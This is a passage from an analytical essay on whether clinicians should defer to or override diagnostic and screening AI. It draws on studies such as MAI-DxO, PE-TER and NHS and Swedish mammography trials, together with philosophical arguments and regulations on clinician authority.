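These results could support having physicians defer to the AI while remaining in charge. To argue for removing physicians, Emanuel and colleagues also need evidence that they make the AI's answers worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, and a study in which GPT-4 alone had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians who used it. They attribute such results partly to people's distrust of algorithms and partly to loss of skill.

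They make an exception for radiology, where they think physicians and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. This fits the rest of their argument, which applies only to tasks where the AI is consistently better.

Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and that language models can behave unpredictably when researchers deliberately try to make them fail. They also acknowledge that physicians did as well as AI or better in a few recent studies, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder. Existing liability and payment rules assume that a clinician is involved, which makes it hard to test autonomous AI on real patients.

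Two of the four have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That doesn't make the studies wrong, but the article also depends on which studies it counts. Emanuel and colleagues discount a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet the GPT-4 comparison, which is important to their case against human supervision, also used a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Newer models would probably widen the accuracy gap, but the GPT-4 comparison doesn't measure how well physicians would work with them.

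The American Medical Association opposes the proposal. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that he doubted people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). He may be right about what patients want, but that isn't evidence against the accuracy figures.

The physician Robert Wachter agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, but he objects that patients usually don't know which facts matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received the written case directly. *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler, who object that the laypeople in the study were passing on someone else's symptoms. One of them changed "the worst headache of my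 life", a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain, to a bad headache, which a real patient would be less likely to do.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler also point to AMIE's high marks for taking histories. But the patients were actors, and the physicians had to question them by text chat, which most doctors seldom use. A study of 461 real visits is better evidence. An AI chatted with each patient and recommended a treatment. A physician with access to that recommendation then saw the patient and made their own. The physicians' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This addresses much of the concern about curated facts. It is weaker evidence that physicians make good advice worse, because they may not have read the AI's recommendations.

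### How large the gap is in difficult diagnosis

Microsoft published a fuller study of MAI-DxO in Science in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that most medical AI receives all the symptoms and test results at once, whereas MAI-DxO has to gather them step by step.

In *SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, the system receives a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. At each turn it can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper" with access to the full case supplies the answers, and makes up a realistic test result if the case doesn't include one. A "judge" then scores the final diagnosis against the correct one on a five-point scale, with 4 or 5 counted as correct. The benchmark also adds up the cost of the tests.

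MAI-DxO uses one language model to play five doctors. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), one keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses up to three tests per round, and another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two watch costs and check the work. In one case, a patient had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disorders and never found the cause. MAI-DxO connected the bleeding gums with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy.

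The study used 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the scores in the first three rows below. The last row is from 冯's *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (2026) and covers MIRA, a different system that a team at Heidelberg University Hospital tested on more than 500 emergency cases.

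| Cases and physicians | AI | Physicians | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 61 |
| Journal cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 47 |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 33 |
| MIRA's emergency cases, panel of six physicians from different specialties | 87.8% | 78.1% | 10 |

*The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that an early version of MAI-DxO was right more than four times as often as experienced physicians working without references. When physicians have references, the ratio is now about 2.3 on the journal cases and 1.7 on the emergency cases. MIRA's figures are not directly comparable with Microsoft's, but they suggest that the gap is smaller still when a group of specialists makes the diagnosis.

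The journal chooses its cases because they are puzzling, and a generalist would normally refer such patients to a specialist. Microsoft compared MAI-DxO with individual physicians rather than specialist teams. The study is therefore strong evidence that a generalist facing a baffling case should take the system's diagnosis very seriously, but weaker evidence about what a specialist should do. It also measured diagnoses rather than patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a study of real patients interacting with the system at a Boston hospital.

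### Averages and individual patients

A clinician may accept all of these figures and still object that they are averages. Even if a model is right about 83% of cases, she has to decide whether her patient is among the 17% it gets wrong.

A clinician can sometimes tell when she should not defer to the model. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave a well-known example in the 1950s. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, as he does every week, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. A clinician who sees a swollen calf that the model has not taken into account is in a similar position. So is one whose patient belongs to a group for whom the model has a poor record, because the relevant accuracy is the model's accuracy for patients like that one.

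But the clinician needs a reliable way to spot these exceptions, and feeling sure is not enough. In the knee pain example, with 100 patients and independent errors, only the clinician was right about 7 patients and only the algorithm was right about 27. If she overrides the algorithm for 5 of the 7 and 2 of the 27, total accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but it stays at 90% if she overrides 5 of the 27 instead of 2.

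More generally, suppose the model is right with probability *p* and the clinician with probability *q*, and their errors are independent. Her overrides improve accuracy only if she is more than

[*p* / (1 − *p*)] / [*q* / (1 − *q*)]

times as likely to override when she alone is right as when the model alone is right. This comes to about 3.9 in the knee example. For Microsoft's journal cases, with physicians using references, it is about 8.7. For its emergency cases it is 4.5, and for MIRA's comparison it is only 2. If the clinician and the model tend to fail on the same patients, she has to be more selective than these figures suggest.

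People often overestimate their ability to judge when to override a model. *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1989) reviewed research comparing experts with statistical formulas and concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. Those formulas were far simpler than today's models, so they probably missed more of the useful information that clinicians had.

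A hospital can learn when clinicians should override a model by recording their reasons for each override and the patient's eventual diagnosis. It might find that physicians are usually right when they act on a fact missing from the record, such as a swollen calf, and usually wrong when they act on a sense of unease. It could then let them override the model freely when they have such a fact, but ask for a second physician's opinion when they have only unease.

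## The view that the model is an instrument and the clinician keeps the authority

On the instrument view, a diagnostic model should have the same role as a laboratory analyser, however accurate it becomes. An analyser measures potassium far better than any doctor could guess it, and the doctor accepts its figure but keeps the authority to decide what to do about the patient. Defenders of the view argue that authority in medicine requires more than a record of accuracy, but they disagree about what else it requires. Some say knowledge of causes, and others say understanding, the ability to give reasons or responsibility for the patient.

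### Knowing why as well as what

*Epistemic authority and medical AI* (Kerasidou and Kerasidou, 2025) builds on the work of the philosopher Dylan Popowicz, who holds that a doctor's authority comes from the practice of medicine rather than from the doctor herself. Patients have reason to listen to her because she knows how to inquire in a way that tends to reach good answers. She can tell them what counts as a good reason to believe something and how strong the evidence is.

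Kerasidou and Kerasidou argue that medical inquiry aims to identify causes, whereas machine learning finds correlations in a particular dataset. A model can predict an illness well without representing its causes. They conclude that, for now, medical AI should "submit to the epistemic authority of medical practice" and serve as one of its tools.

A well-known model of pneumonia deaths learned from hospital records that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. This was true only because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved lives. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home because of the low predicted risk would be withholding the treatment that kept the risk low.

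The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that much of medicine still rests on experience without theory. Theories about causes have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many had expected to help, but they developed more lung cancer than people who did not take the supplements.

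Kerasidou and Kerasidou answer that medicine tries to close such gaps, for example through randomised trials, rather than simply accepting them. But this answer also helps London's argument, because a randomised trial can show that a treatment works without showing how. Researchers can test a model in the same way, by randomly assigning some clinicians to use it and comparing patient outcomes. A model that improved outcomes in such a trial would have the support of medicine's own methods, even if nobody could explain its predictions.

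The trial would support only the use that the researchers tested. The pneumonia model predicted who would die under the usual care, not who could safely go home. The argument from causes therefore gives a doctor good reason to control what she uses a prediction for, but little reason to doubt the prediction itself. A model may be the best available source on whether a scan shows a tumour even if it cannot determine what counts as good medical evidence.

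### Understanding, reasons and responsibility

*Experts or Authorities?*, by Andrea Ferrario, Alessandro Facchini and Alberto Termine, argues that expertise requires understanding. In Kerasidou and Kerasidou's summary, someone who understands a subject can recognise that a claim is true, appreciate why its truth matters and act on it. A model can do none of these things. *New Publication*, a summary from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, adds that AI can have only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

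Ferrario and his co-authors allow for a stronger kind of authority. They argue that when a clinician has learned to use a model well, the two form a hybrid agent, which can be both an expert and an authority. This is a natural description of a radiologist whose software has become part of how she reads a scan. It is less helpful when the two disagree, because if she thinks a lump is benign and the model classifies it as malignant, the hybrid has no verdict for her to follow. Her understanding of the model also doesn't guarantee that the pair will be more accurate than the model alone. Only experiments can establish whether they are.

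On Hauswald's functional account, a lack of understanding would not disqualify a model. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend the comparison between AI and human experts on similar grounds. They say the comparison was meant to show that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that it is an expert. They also suggest that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

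The potassium analyser supports part of their case, since it is plainly an instrument and doctors still accept its results. Calling a model an instrument therefore doesn't show that clinicians should give its output less weight. The stronger claim is that clinicians who accept an instrument's answer to one question still make the decision about the patient.

In *The Deception of Certainty*, Funer (2022) argues that London overlooks a difference between an opaque doctor and an opaque model. When reports of rare side effects from COVID-19 vaccines appeared in 2021, many patients asked their doctors what the risks meant for them. A doctor could explain where the figures came from and why she still recommended the vaccine. The patient could then judge whether her reasons made sense, which isn't possible with an opaque model.

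But people's explanations are less informative than they seem. A dermatologist who recognises a melanoma at a glance may work out her reasons only after someone asks for them. Funer's argument is more persuasive for decisions that depend on a patient's goals, such as whether to continue life-sustaining treatment. He accepts opaque models for narrowly medical questions but would demand more insight into a model as the moral stakes rise.

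Sparrow and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's output can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for it. This fits the way doctors use blood tests, since a laboratory takes responsibility for each result. But a hospital or developer could also take responsibility for a model's results, so those results could meet the condition even if the model understood nothing.

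*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* adds that a clinician cannot transfer her accountability to a tool, because a tool has no capacity for moral choice. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge, but it doesn't make the clinician better at determining the facts. A trial judge, for example, is responsible for the verdict but may accept a DNA result that she could not have produced or checked herself.

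### A small clot and a risk of bleeding

Pozzi and colleagues think it is a mistake to ask whether the clinician or the model has the authority. They imagine a 75-year-old who comes to an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A CT scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Untreated embolisms can be fatal, but this one is small and lies in a minor artery, and doctors disagree about whether such clots always need treatment. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, or "blood thinner", which can cause serious bleeding. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut.

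The hospital has used PE-TER, a fictional AI system, for more than five years, and its recommendations are about as good as those of human clinicians. PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. Dr Parker, an experienced physician, would rather give no drugs and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and worried about taking anticoagulants again after bad experiences with them.

Pozzi and colleagues object to deference because PE-TER and Dr Parker draw on different evidence. PE-TER can compare the patient with many similar ones, while Dr Parker can see how the patient is doing and hear what the patient is afraid of. They also object that studies often exaggerate AI's accuracy, but results such as MAI-DxO's have weakened this objection, at least for diagnosis.

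A clinician who can always overrule the system might reject good advice simply because she distrusts algorithms. Pozzi and colleagues give the example of the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, where five people were seriously injured in 2015 after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They acknowledge that they have no documented medical equivalent, and that researchers have hardly studied whether wrongly overruling AI harms patients.

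They also doubt that the rule of disagreement, which calls in a second physician, would help here. An embolism needs prompt treatment, and the second physician might prefer a drug that dissolves clots, which would leave the hospital with three recommendations instead of two.

Their own solution is for Dr Parker to treat PE-TER's recommendation as information, without obeying or dismissing it. She might reconsider and prescribe a short course of anticoagulants. Neither she nor PE-TER would then be an authority in Keren's sense, a source whose word gives others a reason to disregard their own evidence.

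The case suits this conclusion because PE-TER is only about as good as the clinicians and the dispute is about treatment. The case is less informative about situations where the model has a much better record than the doctor and the disagreement is over what a scan shows.

### What accuracy can settle

Pathologists, later scans or follow-up can often show whether a diagnosis was correct. A treatment recommendation is harder to check because the best option depends partly on what the patient wants, even if doctors know what would happen to 100 patients like Dr Parker's under each option.

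| Treatment | Patients with another serious clot | Patients with a serious bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 4 | 2 |
| Short course | 2.5 | 4 |
| Full dose | 1 | 6 |

Compared with monitoring, the full dose prevents 3 clots and causes 4 bleeds. A patient who thinks a clot and a bleed are equally bad should choose monitoring. One who thinks a clot is twice as bad should choose the full dose, because preventing 3 clots is then worth as much as preventing 6 bleeds. The two options are equally good for a patient who thinks a clot is a third worse than a bleed.

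PE-TER's estimates could match Dr Parker's on every number in this table, and the two could still recommend different treatments. Asking the patient might resolve that difference, but more accurate predictions would not.

The table also shows that a compromise isn't always sensible. The short course prevents half as many clots as the full dose and causes half as many extra bleeds, so it is never better than both of the other options. If it prevented nearly all the clots and caused only one extra bleed, it would be the best choice for some patients. Dr Parker needs evidence about the short course itself, because its position between two recommendations doesn't show that it is a good choice.

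Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, argues that deciding what to do requires premises about what matters to the patient as well as premises about the facts. Even accurate predictions from a model cannot supply the premises about what matters to the patient. Holm's imaginary patient, Hannah, may reject a treatment because it would stop her from doing something she loves, or because her religion forbids it.

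Holm also thinks that doctors and patients who decide together need an explanation of the model's output, not just proof that the model is accurate. This requirement is often too strict, as it is for the choice between breast operations. Reliable figures for the risk of clots and bleeds would give the patient most of what they need to choose.

Values can affect a diagnosis too. If treating a healthy person does harm *H* and treating a sick one does good *B*, then treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above

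*H* / (*H* + *B*).

If the benefit of treating someone with a disease is nine times the harm of treating someone without it, a doctor should treat any patient whose chance of having the disease is above 10%. When software reports a 12% chance, the clinician and patient can weigh the benefit and harm themselves, but when it reports only "positive" or "negative", whoever chose the threshold has already done this for them.

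The available figures suggest that doctors use AI for treatment as well as diagnosis, rather than keeping treatment for themselves. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* cites a March survey by the American Medical Association in which 30% of physicians who used AI did so to create treatment plans, compared with 17% who did so to help with diagnoses.

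### Sorting disagreements by kind

Pozzi and colleagues propose that clinicians ask what a disagreement is about before deciding how to respond. They distinguish disagreements about evidence, about how much weight to give it, and about values. The last column of the table lists a suggested response to each.

| Source of the disagreement | In the embolism case | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Dr Parker has examined and spoken to the patient, and PE-TER has not | Enter the missing facts or order another test |
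| Weight | Both know about the earlier bleeding but count it differently | Look at what happened to patients with similar histories |
| Values | PE-TER guards against a clot and Dr Parker against a bleed | Ask which outcome the patient fears more |

Both recommendations in the last row are cautious, but each is meant to avoid a different danger, so telling Dr Parker to "be careful" would not help her choose.

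Dr Parker cannot easily tell which kind of disagreement she has, because a bare recommendation of "full dose" could result from any of the three. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the more kinds of evidence a system uses, the harder it becomes for a clinician to see how it weighs them. The system could help by reporting its estimated risks of clotting and bleeding separately. If its estimates match hers, the disagreement is probably about values. If they differ, she should look for a missing fact or a difference in weighting.

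Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard protocol for handling disagreements because the causes vary so much. But sorting out a disagreement also takes time, and they object to second opinions partly for that reason. A busy emergency department probably needs a default, such as following the model unless a listed exception applies, even if staff sometimes have good reason to depart from it.

In *Computer Says*, Starke, Drogt and Jongsma suggest software designs that would make such disagreements easier to handle. The software could show how uncertain its predictions are, prompt the clinician to justify her own view, or warn her that a recommendation leaves out the patient's experience. Such a warning would have made it clear to Dr Parker that PE-TER had no information about the patient's worries. Jongsma also co-wrote the paper with Pozzi, so the editorial develops the proposal rather than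 testing it independently.

Some evidence suggests that doctors already look for options beyond following or overriding the AI. *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* asked cardiologists what they would do if AI contradicted them about whether a patient had coronary artery disease. They most often said they would order more investigations. Many would ask a colleague or review the patient's other results, and only a few would do nothing further. The patients were hypothetical, and extra tests cost money and can cause harm. But the same paper found that real disagreements between the AI and clinicians were concentrated among patients with several cardiovascular risk factors or established disease. If those are also the harder cases, a disagreement may be a useful sign that a patient needs more attention.

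### How rules give the clinician the last word

Law and professional policy mostly favour the instrument view. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output", understand the system's limitations and remain aware of automation bias. These requirements have not yet taken effect for AI in medical devices. The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance also says that clinicians should be able to override AI decisions.

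The American Medical Association's 2024 policy calls for a human who can intervene in medical decisions, "with few exceptions". The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, similarly says that AI should complement physicians' decision-making rather than replace it.

Pozzi and colleagues complain that such rules don't tell clinicians when to override. That is true, but the rules also allow more deference than they may appear to. A clinician who can override a model could still follow it in 99 cases out of 100. The rules give her the final decision but don't specify how she should reach it.

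Article 14 warns about relying on AI too much but has no matching warning about ignoring its good advice. In the interviews for *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, several cardiologists and patients wanted professionals to check AI results and overrule them when necessary. Some cardiologists also said they would rely on the system if it confirmed what they already thought, a practice that would make them more confident without letting the system correct them.

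Not every health authority requires a clinician for each case. Kerasidou and Kerasidou note that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has approved a skin cancer detection system that can also work autonomously.

US law more directly addresses whether clinicians can check the software. Since 2016, it has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating a patient. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language.

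Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, even though a radiologist can look at the same image herself. The FDA therefore regulates mammography software as a device.

### Can a clinician review a forecast?

Suppose a model uses thousands of entries in a patient's record to predict a 12% chance of a stroke within a year. The clinician can check that the record has the right blood pressure and find out whether the developers tested the model on similar patients. But even if the model is a simple formula, she cannot tell from this patient alone whether 12% is correct, because checking that requires the outcomes of many patients with the same score.

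Even 100 such patients would be too few to measure the risk precisely. If the true risk were 12%, the number of strokes could easily range from about 6 to 18 by chance. With 1,000 patients, the range would narrow to about 100 to 140. One clinician is unlikely to see enough such patients to check the forecast from her own experience, but a large hospital or group of hospitals could.

Whether a clinician can independently review a forecast therefore depends on what "basis" means. If it means the reasoning that led from this patient's record to the 12%, she can review a short formula but usually not a large neural network. If it means the evidence that past forecasts came true, she can review either, provided someone has collected that evidence before the patient arrives. The second kind of review is more useful for deciding how far to trust a forecast, although it covers the model's past accuracy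 and not this patient's forecast.

The US exemption sensibly excludes software that clinicians cannot independently review. Such software generally comes under device regulation, where the FDA can ask for evidence that it works. Some of the checking then moves from clinicians to the regulator. A hospital still has to find out whether the model works on its own patients, as experience with the Epic Sepsis Model showed.

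The right to override a forecast is of limited use to a clinician who cannot tell when the forecast is wrong. If she only feels that a forecast of 12% is too high, neither that right nor her responsibility for the patient gives her a better estimate.

### Liability for following or overriding AI

Rules that give clinicians the final decision can leave them with most of the blame. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *Clinician in the loop* (2026) that requiring clinicians to oversee AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors, and that patients cannot rely on this oversight as a failsafe. Doctors who are responsible for catching errors need a realistic way to do so, which they may not have when the model makes a forecast.

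Experiments with mock jurors give some idea of how courts might treat a clinician who accepts or rejects an AI's advice. In 2021, the legal scholars Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer published an experiment in which about 2,000 US adults read about a doctor who received treatment advice from an AI system. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if he accepted the advice than if he rejected it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care did not protect him in the same way.

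In a 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the abnormality than if the radiologist had worked without AI. If the AI had missed it too, they treated the radiologist about the same as one who had worked without AI.

The participants read only a short description, whereas a real jury would hear from expert witnesses and deliberate. The lawsuits in the second experiment also concerned only missed disease, so they don't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and caused an unnecessary biopsy. Still, the results suggest that overriding a correct flag is legally risky.

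That risk could undermine the independent judgment that the rules are supposed to protect. In the earlier screening example, only about 2% of patients had cancer when an equally accurate model flagged a scan that the radiologist had cleared. A radiologist worried about being sued for missing those cancers might recall every such patient, even when a second look at the scan gave her good reason to clear it. The model's flags would then determine whom she recalled, even though she formally made the decision.

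*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that hospitals need a structured procedure for resolving such conflicts, because extra information about the model or an explanation of its output may not be enough. A standardised algorithm could settle them quickly and consistently, but might miss what is unusual about the patient. A second physician could take the context into account, at greater cost. Involving patients respects their autonomy, but they usually cannot judge whether the doctor or the model is more likely to be right about a diagnosis, although they are much better able to say whether they would rather risk a clot or a bleed.

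## Mammography: how a model works as one of two readers

Breast screening is a good test of the peer view because a radiologist and a model do the same job there. Both assess the same X-rays to determine whether a woman should come back for more tests. Their accuracy is similar, and a few years of follow-up usually show which was right. Screening programmes also had a procedure for settling disagreements between readers of equal standing long before they used AI.

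### Double reading and arbitration

The UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Its guidance for England, *Breast screening* (2024), requires two people to read each mammogram. Most are radiologists or specially trained radiographers. The process runs as follows:

1. The first reader examines the images, normally two of each breast, compares them with any earlier mammograms, and decides whether to recall the woman.
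2. The second reader does the same. Some services hide the first reader's decision ("blind reading") and others don't.
3. If both readers clear the woman, she returns to routine screening.
4. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where a third reader or a small panel decides. Some services also arbitrate when both readers want to recall her.
5. A recalled woman attends an assessment clinic for further tests, which may include a biopsy.

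Double reading finds about 10% more cancers, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *Single Reader Hit and Miss Rates in the Breast Screening Service*, but without arbitration it also leads to more recalls. Arbitrators don't review mammograms that both readers cleared, so they can't find a cancer that both missed. They can only overturn a reader's recommendation to recall, which spares many healthy women a recall but sometimes sends a woman with cancer home.

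Researchers group the cancers by when they are found. Screen-detected cancers are found through the mammogram being evaluated. Interval cancers are found between that screen and the next, often because the woman notices a symptom, and next-round cancers are found at the following screen. Only some interval and next-round cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram, so a study that counts them all will report a much lower sensitivity than one that counts only screen-detected cancers.

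A model can replace the second reader, in which case its disagreements with the first reader go to arbitration. It can also act as an extra reader that checks mammograms two people have already cleared, or do triage, where its score determines how many people read each mammogram. Its judgment counts somewhat like a peer's in the first two roles, but not in triage. In all three, it can also draw boxes around suspicious areas.

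*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) supports using AI as the second reader. Google's system outperformed all six radiologists in one comparison, with an area under the curve 11.5 percentage points above their average. In a simulation of UK double reading, it reduced the second reader's workload by 88% while accuracy stayed about the same. But a simulation can't show how arbitrators will respond when the system disagrees with a colleague.

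### Google's system on its own

Nature Cancer published two linked studies of a newer version of the system in March 2026. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran it on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS services. They compared its decisions with those of the original readers, using 39 months of follow-up to identify the cancers.

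The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. This means about 208 more cancers detected and about 1,000 more false alarms, or about five more false alarms for each additional cancer. The system flagged a quarter of the interval cancers, but marked the exact location in only 58% of those.

The averages combine very different results from first and later screens. Among women attending for the first time, the system recalled 7.1% and the first reader 11.8%, and the system found at least as many cancers. On later screens, the system found more cancers than the readers did but also recalled more women. The results probably differ because readers can compare a later mammogram with earlier ones, whereas this system analyses only the current images. Philosophers usually require peers to have much the same evidence, and the reader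 and the system do at a first screen, but the reader has more at later screens.

Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with the system would raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate all recalls, and by 20.2% at services that arbitrate only disagreements. Total reading time would fall by 32%. The estimate did not account for how arbitrators would respond to the AI's flags, which the companion study examined.

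They also ran the system at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. It initially recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had set its thresholds using images from about 2016, and by 2023 the services had newer X-ray machines and the readers had become more selective. New thresholds lowered the system's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%. A model that performs as a radiologist's peer on one year's data may therefore need adjusting to do so on data from another year.

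### What arbitrators did with the AI's recalls

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested the step that simulations leave out. They started with 50,000 women from two London screening centres. Excluding those whose mammograms the AI couldn't process, such as women with breast implants, and a few with incomplete records left 45,602 women.

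The researchers applied two versions of double reading to each woman's case. One used both readers' original decisions. The other kept the first reader's decision but replaced the second reader's with the AI's. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every case that either reader wanted to recall.

Twenty-two qualified readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the 8,732 cases that the two versions produced. For each case, the pair looked at the woman's current and earlier mammograms, and then at the original readers' opinions. In the AI version, they saw the first reader's opinion and the AI's boxes, but no score or explanation from the AI. The mammograms were several years old, so the decisions didn't affect the women's care.

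| | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and AI, before arbitration | Person and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Screen-detected cancers | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

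In the "before" columns, a flag from either reader counts as a recall. The figure for screen-detected cancers is 100% by definition, since these are the cancers the original readers caught.

Before arbitration, the first reader and the AI together had flagged about 70 more cancers than the two human readers had. After arbitration, the lead was about 9 cancers, which could easily be chance. Warren and colleagues conclude that replacing the second reader with AI was no worse than the usual arrangement, but didn't find cancers earlier. Most of the gain that Kelly and colleagues had estimated disappeared once real people arbitrated.

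The AI version needed 46% fewer screening reads, even after counting the women whose mammograms two people would still have to read, but 53% more arbitrations. Arbitrations rose by 142% at the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, and by 22% at the other, which was already arbitrating most of the same cases. Warren and colleagues put the saving in reading time at 36% to 44%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single read. Applying that assumption to their published counts gives a saving of about a third, close to Kelly and colleagues' 32%.

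In this study, arbitrators also overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026), Google's own account of the research, repeats the figure. Of these cancers, 13 were screen-detected, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The AI also recalled 3,124 women without cancer whose cases went to arbitration, and the arbitrators correctly overruled it on 2,307 of them, or 74%.

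The arbitrators were good at keeping the cancers that the original readers had found, but did much worse with the ones those readers had missed. The AI's reported sensitivity implies that it flagged about 105 interval and next-round cancers. The arbitrators overruled 80 of those flags, or about 76%, which is almost the same as the share of false alarms they overruled. They could hardly tell the AI's correct flags on missed cancers from its mistakes.

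However, some of those "correct" flags were correct by luck. Experts had recorded the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had boxed something other than the cancer in 36 of them. An arbitrator who saw nothing wrong in the box was right about it, even though the woman had cancer elsewhere. The AI had marked the cancer in another 44 women, though in 20 of these it had also marked other places. The remaining four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had found one and missed another.

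Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why arbitrators dismissed the flags. Three quarters of the 93 women had earlier mammograms, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version, so readers may have seen no change and decided there was nothing to worry about. These cases also had more misplaced boxes than other cancers did, which may have distracted the readers. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, and 12 said it was unreliable when earlier images existed.

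Lange's rule allows a clinician to use an earlier mammogram as evidence against the model because the model didn't use it. This is a sensible reason to overrule the model, but a cancer can look stable for years, and the 93 cases suggest that a sensible reason can still be wrong often enough to matter.

### Whether readers discount an AI's flags

The NHS arbitrators might have dismissed the same findings if a colleague had marked them. A Swedish trial allows a more direct comparison. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues studied live screening of 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI each read every mammogram independently. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists met to decide whether to recall her.

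| Who flagged the mammogram | Women flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 |
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 |

The radiologists were three times as likely to recall a woman if a colleague had flagged her as if only the AI had. Of the women they recalled after an AI flag, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% after a colleague's flag. These percentages alone don't show that the radiologists made a mistake, because anyone who picks only the most suspicious flags will find cancer in a larger share of them. The counts are stronger evidence, because the AI and the colleagues made about the same number of flags, and the AI's led to the detection of twice as many cancers even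 though the radiologists recalled only a third as many women.

The middle rows are more surprising. Of the 629 women flagged by both radiologists but not the AI, 9 turned out to have cancer, compared with 61 of the 632 flagged by the AI and only one radiologist. We would expect this if two radiologists tend to make the same mistakes and the AI makes different ones.

It is still unclear how many cancers the radiologists dismissed. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* notes that the researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed. Those figures could show that the radiologists were right to dismiss most of the cases that only the AI flagged, or that they missed many cancers.

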